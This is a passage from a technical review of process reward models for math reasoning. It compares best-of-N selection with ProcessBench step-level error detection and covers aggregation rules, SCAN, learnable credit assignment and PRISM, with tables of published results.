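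QwQ-32B-Preview shows how much the treatment of ties can matter. It had an F1 score of 71.5 on ProcessBench. When it marked each step right or wrong and the researchers chose the solution with the largest share of right steps, it reached only 65.3% in best-of-8, below majority voting. When it compared the same solutions in pairs in a knockout tournament, it reached 67.6%. Many solutions probably had no step that QwQ marked as wrong, so the first method couldn't choose among them.

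The example shows how a reversal could happen, but the evidence that this mechanism caused the reversal Zhang and colleagues observed is weak. Solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step should matter most on the olympiad benchmarks, since ProcessBench found a wrong step in about a third of the OlympiadBench solutions with correct answers. Yet in best-of-8 on OlympiadBench, the PRM trained on human labels beat the one trained on Qwen's Monte Carlo data by 0.4 points.

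### Errors in solutions with right answers

Zhang and colleagues also measured how often each PRM found the labeled error in the 521 ProcessBench solutions that reach the correct answer despite containing one. Their averages give the seven GSM8K solutions as much weight as the 259 from Omni-MATH, so the last column of the table below pools all 521 instead. The first two columns cover only the MATH part. The figures for its 500 solutions with wrong answers, included for comparison, are calculated from the published overall accuracies.

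| Reward model | MATH, wrong answer (500) | MATH, right answer (94) | All right answers (521) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Math-Shepherd data | 21% | 10% | 4% |
| RLHFlow, Mistral data | 23% | 14% | 10% |
| EurusPRM-Stage2 | 38% | 28% | 21% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 47% | 27% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, PRM800K | 48% | 50% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 68% | 68% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 74% | 77% | 66% |

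Skywork-PRM-7B and the PRM trained on PRM800K locate errors equally often when the final answer is wrong. When the answer is right, Skywork's rate falls by 20 points, while the other's stays about the same. Skywork and the three models above it apparently rely partly on the final answer, or on signs that the solution will reach it. Errors that still lead to right answers may also be harder to spot, but then the PRM800K model and Qwen's own PRMs should have done worse on them too.

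These differences are stronger evidence for the study's argument than the reversed ranking, because they are large and concern exactly the solutions that best-of-N scores incorrectly. Even so, the best PRM missed the error or placed it at the wrong step in a third of the 521 cases.

### Low scores on the last step

When step scores are combined by taking their product or minimum, one low score can give a whole solution a low score. Zhang and colleagues looked at where each PRM gave its lowest score. For EurusPRM-Stage1, EurusPRM-Stage2, Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B and Skywork-PRM-7B, the lowest score was on the last step in more than 40% of the solutions. The share was much lower for the two PRMs the team released. Since the last step usually contains the final answer, the researchers conclude that optimizing PRMs for best-of-N has made them behave more like ORMs.

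The observation is useful, but it doesn't establish that cause. An accurate value model would give many last steps low scores even if nobody had optimized it for best-of-N. An unfinished solution can still recover from an error, but once it gives a wrong final answer, its chance of success is zero. If about a third of the solutions are wrong, a perfect value model would give its lowest score to the last step in about a third of all cases. The high shares may therefore result from training on Monte Carlo or final-answer labels.

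*The Weakest Link Tells It All* describes a clearer case of a PRM turning into an ORM. The researchers trained a PRM on final-answer labels, using the highest error probability at any step as the prediction for the whole solution. The PRM soon gave meaningful predictions only at the last step and a trivial value at every other step. The last step was enough to predict the label, so training did not require the model to judge the earlier ones. Such a PRM could still score well on a best-of-N test.

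### Which step score should count

A PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels may need a different aggregation rule from one trained on human labels. If each step score is the probability that the step is correct, multiplying the scores makes sense. If it is the probability of eventually reaching the right answer, each score already reflects all the previous steps, so the last score is the natural summary.

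Suppose a value model scores the steps of one solution 0.3, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0. The scores rise because the policy model found a way to solve a problem that looked hard at first. A second solution gets 0.6, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. Ranking by the minimum score selects the second solution, 0.4 against 0.3, although its last score suggests it will probably fail. Ranking by the last score selects the first.

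Zhang and colleagues report that the last score worked significantly better for PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels, and that the product and the minimum worked better for those trained on human or judge labels. Their detailed best-of-8 results with the 7B policy model are less uniform:

| Reward model | Training labels | Product | Minimum | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Math-Shepherd data | Monte Carlo | 64.3 | 64.9 | 65.4 |
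| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Monte Carlo | 64.2 | 64.5 | 64.1 |
| RLHFlow, Mistral data | Monte Carlo | 64.2 | 63.4 | 63.9 |
| RLHFlow, DeepSeek data | Monte Carlo | 64.9 | 63.5 | 63.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, PRM800K | Human | 64.9 | 65.6 | 64.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Monte Carlo and judge | 67.6 | 67.1 | 66.1 |
| EurusPRM-Stage1 | Final answers | 61.6 | 62.5 | 58.8 |
| EurusPRM-Stage2 | Final answers | 62.0 | 63.0 | 58.9 |

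Using the last score works best for only one of the four PRMs trained purely on Monte Carlo labels. Much of the shortfall comes from the multiple-choice MMLU questions. Without them, the last score would be best or tied for best for three of the four. With the 72B policy model, the last score never beats the product for these four PRMs, so the best rule also depends on which model wrote the solutions.

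Changing the scoring rule can move a best-of-8 score by about one point, as much as the difference that made the rankings disagree. That difference therefore can't be attributed to the labels alone. Using the minimum step score raises the PRM800K model to 65.6%, 0.3 points behind the 65.9% that Qwen's Monte Carlo model reached with the product of step scores. The Monte Carlo model might also improve under another rule, so the gap need not close.

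### The EurusPRM results

The two EurusPRM models had the lowest best-of-8 scores in the study, more than four points below majority voting. They use the implicit method of Yuan and colleagues, which can produce negative step scores. The product of two negative scores is positive, so multiplying step scores makes little sense unless a tester first converts them to probabilities. Yuan and colleagues used the minimum step score instead.

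The wrong rule explains only part of the poor result, because using the minimum raised the two models' scores by only 0.9 and 1.0 points. Ding and colleagues later tested the same two models with the same policy model and the minimum rule on four of the seven benchmarks. The table compares their averages with those of Zhang and colleagues on the same four.

| | Zhang and colleagues, minimum | Ding and colleagues, minimum |
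|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 69.0 | 68.7 |
| EurusPRM-Stage1 | 65.9 | 68.3 |
| EurusPRM-Stage2 | 66.3 | 69.2 |

Majority voting gave almost the same result in both studies, so chance differences in the sampled solutions are unlikely to explain the gap. The two teams probably implemented the scoring differently, for example in how they formatted the solutions or divided them into steps. The low EurusPRM scores are therefore weak evidence about the implicit method and should carry little weight in a comparison of the two tests.

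### Reasons to keep best-of-N

Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping best-of-N and adding a step-level test. Their results show that one PRM can do well on both. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 67.6% in best-of-8, beating majority voting on all seven benchmarks, and 73.5 on ProcessBench. The next-best public PRM of similar size scored 64.9% and 56.5.

This PRM had an advantage in best-of-8, however, because it started from the policy model's own weights and learned from solutions by Qwen's mathematics models. With the 72B policy model, it still led PRMs of its size, but its 69.9% was just below majority voting's 70.2%.

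Best-of-8 and ProcessBench rankings of the twelve reward models in the study's main comparison have a rank correlation of about 0.6, where 1 means identical order. This agreement depends on the three strongest models, all from the Qwen team. Without them, the correlation drops to about 0.1, so both tests separate very good reward models from mediocre ones but rank the mediocre ones differently.

Someone who wants only correct final answers also has good reason to trust best-of-N over an F1 score, because it measures the intended use, provided that the policy model, the problems and N are realistic. The 72B ORM would be a good choice for them despite its low F1 score. Zhang and colleagues also tried using PRM scores during generation, where better step checking should help most. At each step, the policy model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated eight candidates and the 72B PRM selected one. This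 method scored 66.6%, compared with 66.5% when the ORM selected from eight complete solutions. The researchers note that the highest-scoring next step need not lead to the right answer, and that a value model may be better suited to this kind of search.

How much a higher F1 score means also depends on how reliable the step labels are. Experts often disagree about flawed reasoning, as ProcessBench's discarded solutions showed, while a final numerical answer is much less ambiguous. This is a reason not to treat a small F1 difference as decisive, but it isn't a reason to prefer best-of-N when the reasoning matters.

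### SCAN: agreement with one policy model, not with another

Ding and colleagues developed SCAN to reduce the noise in Monte Carlo labels without help from a stronger judge. It labels steps only for problems that the labeling model solves often enough. It softens the labels of the two steps before the apparent error, since the true error often comes slightly earlier. It also divides each step's success rate by the model's solve rate on the problem, so that correct steps don't get low scores just because the labeling model is weak. By the researchers' measure, SCAN reduced the noise to 29.4% for the Qwen model and 19.1% for the Llama model.

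They then ran best-of-8 with two policy models, using the minimum rule. The averages cover GSM8K, MATH, College Math and OlympiadBench.

| Reward model | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Best-of-8, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | | 68.7 | 53.2 |
| UniversalPRM-7B | 74.3 | 69.8 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 70.1 | 55.4 |
| SCAN-Pro | 59.1 | 70.1 | 57.2 |
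| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, PRM800K | 56.5 | 69.3 | 56.3 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 42.1 | 69.3 | 57.5 |
| EurusPRM-Stage2 | 31.3 | 69.2 | 57.4 |
| RLHFlow, Mistral data | 28.4 | 68.7 | 53.3 |

SCAN-Pro ties with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B when the Qwen policy model writes the solutions, although its F1 score is 14.4 points lower. Ding and colleagues attribute this to the training labels. Monte Carlo labels depend on the outcome, which helps in choosing a whole solution, while labels from a strong judge show exactly where an error is. In a small check of 60 errors, their PRM caught 15 of 20 calculation errors but only 9 of 20 logical errors and 10 of 20 conceptual ones.

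Ten reward models have results in all three columns of their data. The best-of-8 ranking has a correlation of about 0.8 with the ProcessBench ranking when the policy model is Qwen, but only 0.2 when it is Llama. Whether the two tests agree therefore depends on the policy model. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the second-best step checker, falls from joint first in best-of-8 with Qwen to eighth with Llama. Most of the reward models differ by around a point, so the exact ranks aren't reliable, but a fall that large is hard to dismiss. It is another sign that the model's lead in the Qwen study was partly due to its familiarity with the policy model.

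### Learnable credit assignment

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* presents learnable credit assignment (LCA), a method that trains a PRM on final-answer labels alone. For each step, the PRM predicts the probability p that the solution contains an error by that point. A weighted average of these probabilities, with weights proportional to exp(p/α), predicts whether the final answer is wrong. The constant α controls how concentrated the weights are. Steps with a high error probability count most, but every step keeps some weight, which prevents the collapse onto the last step.

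The researchers compared LCA with five other methods, all starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. The best-of-N figure is the average of nine results on MATH-500, from three policy models each tested with 8, 32 and 64 candidates.

| Training method | Aggregation rule | Best-of-N | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCA | Product | 55.2 | 40.2 |
| SCAN, reimplemented | Product | 54.2 | 29.1 |
| Math-Shepherd | Product | 53.8 | 27.8 |
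| PQM | Minimum | 52.0 | 38.1 |
| Implicit PRM | Minimum | 49.6 | 32.5 |
| OmegaPRM | Minimum | 46.1 | 30.8 |

LCA ranks first on both tests, but the order of the other methods differs. SCAN and Math-Shepherd come second and third in best-of-N and have the two lowest F1 scores. As in the Qwen study, Monte Carlo labels seem to produce reward models that are good at selecting answers but poor at locating errors. OmegaPRM doesn't fit this pattern, since it also learns from Monte Carlo labels but comes last in best-of-N.

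The aggregation rules could also explain the ranking. The three methods that used the product took the first three places, and the three that used the minimum took the last three. The researchers used each method's usual rule, which is reasonable for comparing complete systems, but we can't tell from the table how much of the difference comes from the labels and how much from the rule. Applying both rules to the stored step scores from all six methods would help separate the two effects and would take little compute.

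The SCAN row also shows that scores for the same method can differ widely between implementations. Ding and colleagues reported F1 scores of 56.8 and 59.1 for their two SCAN models, about twice the reimplementation's 29.1. The reimplementation used MetaMath-Llemma-7B to write the continuations, whereas the original used Qwen's mathematics models and a small Llama model. SCAN works best when the labeling model's ability suits the problems, so the weaker labeling model may explain much of the gap.

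### PRISM and over-credited steps

Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, examined why PRMs accept wrong steps. On PRMBench, another step-level benchmark, they found that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepted 95.4% of the correct steps but also 69.3% of the wrong ones. They partly blame training data such as PRM800K, in which most steps are correct. A PRM that judges each step separately can do fairly well on such data by accepting almost any plausible step.

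Their method, PRISM, trains the PRM to score a correct next step above an incorrect one after the same partial solution. It creates extra incorrect steps by taking a later step from the same solution and placing it too early. Such a step may be true but doesn't yet follow from the steps before it. This raised the number of training pairs from about 26,000 to 220,000 without new human labels. The share of incorrect steps that the PRM accepted fell from 69.3% to 47.1%, while the share of correct steps that it rejected rose from 4.3% to 12.7%.

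Agrawal and colleagues argue that this trade is worthwhile for best-of-N. A verifier that accepts some wrong solutions is limited by the accuracy ceiling described earlier, however many candidates it scores, while one whose only error is rejecting some correct solutions needs more candidates. But their argument is about whole solutions, while the 69.3% and 47.1% are rates for single steps. Since best-of-N grades only final answers, a PRM that stops over-crediting steps will do better on this test only if it also rejects more solutions with wrong answers.

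PRISM improved on Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B in both ProcessBench and best-of-N, and the best-of-N gains were especially large when Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote the solutions. The two tests thus agree about this pair of PRMs, but the researchers used weighted best-of-N rather than the usual version. Weighting gives less influence to a single over-credited solution. They also used only 100 of the MATH-500 problems, so at 50% accuracy each result would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points.
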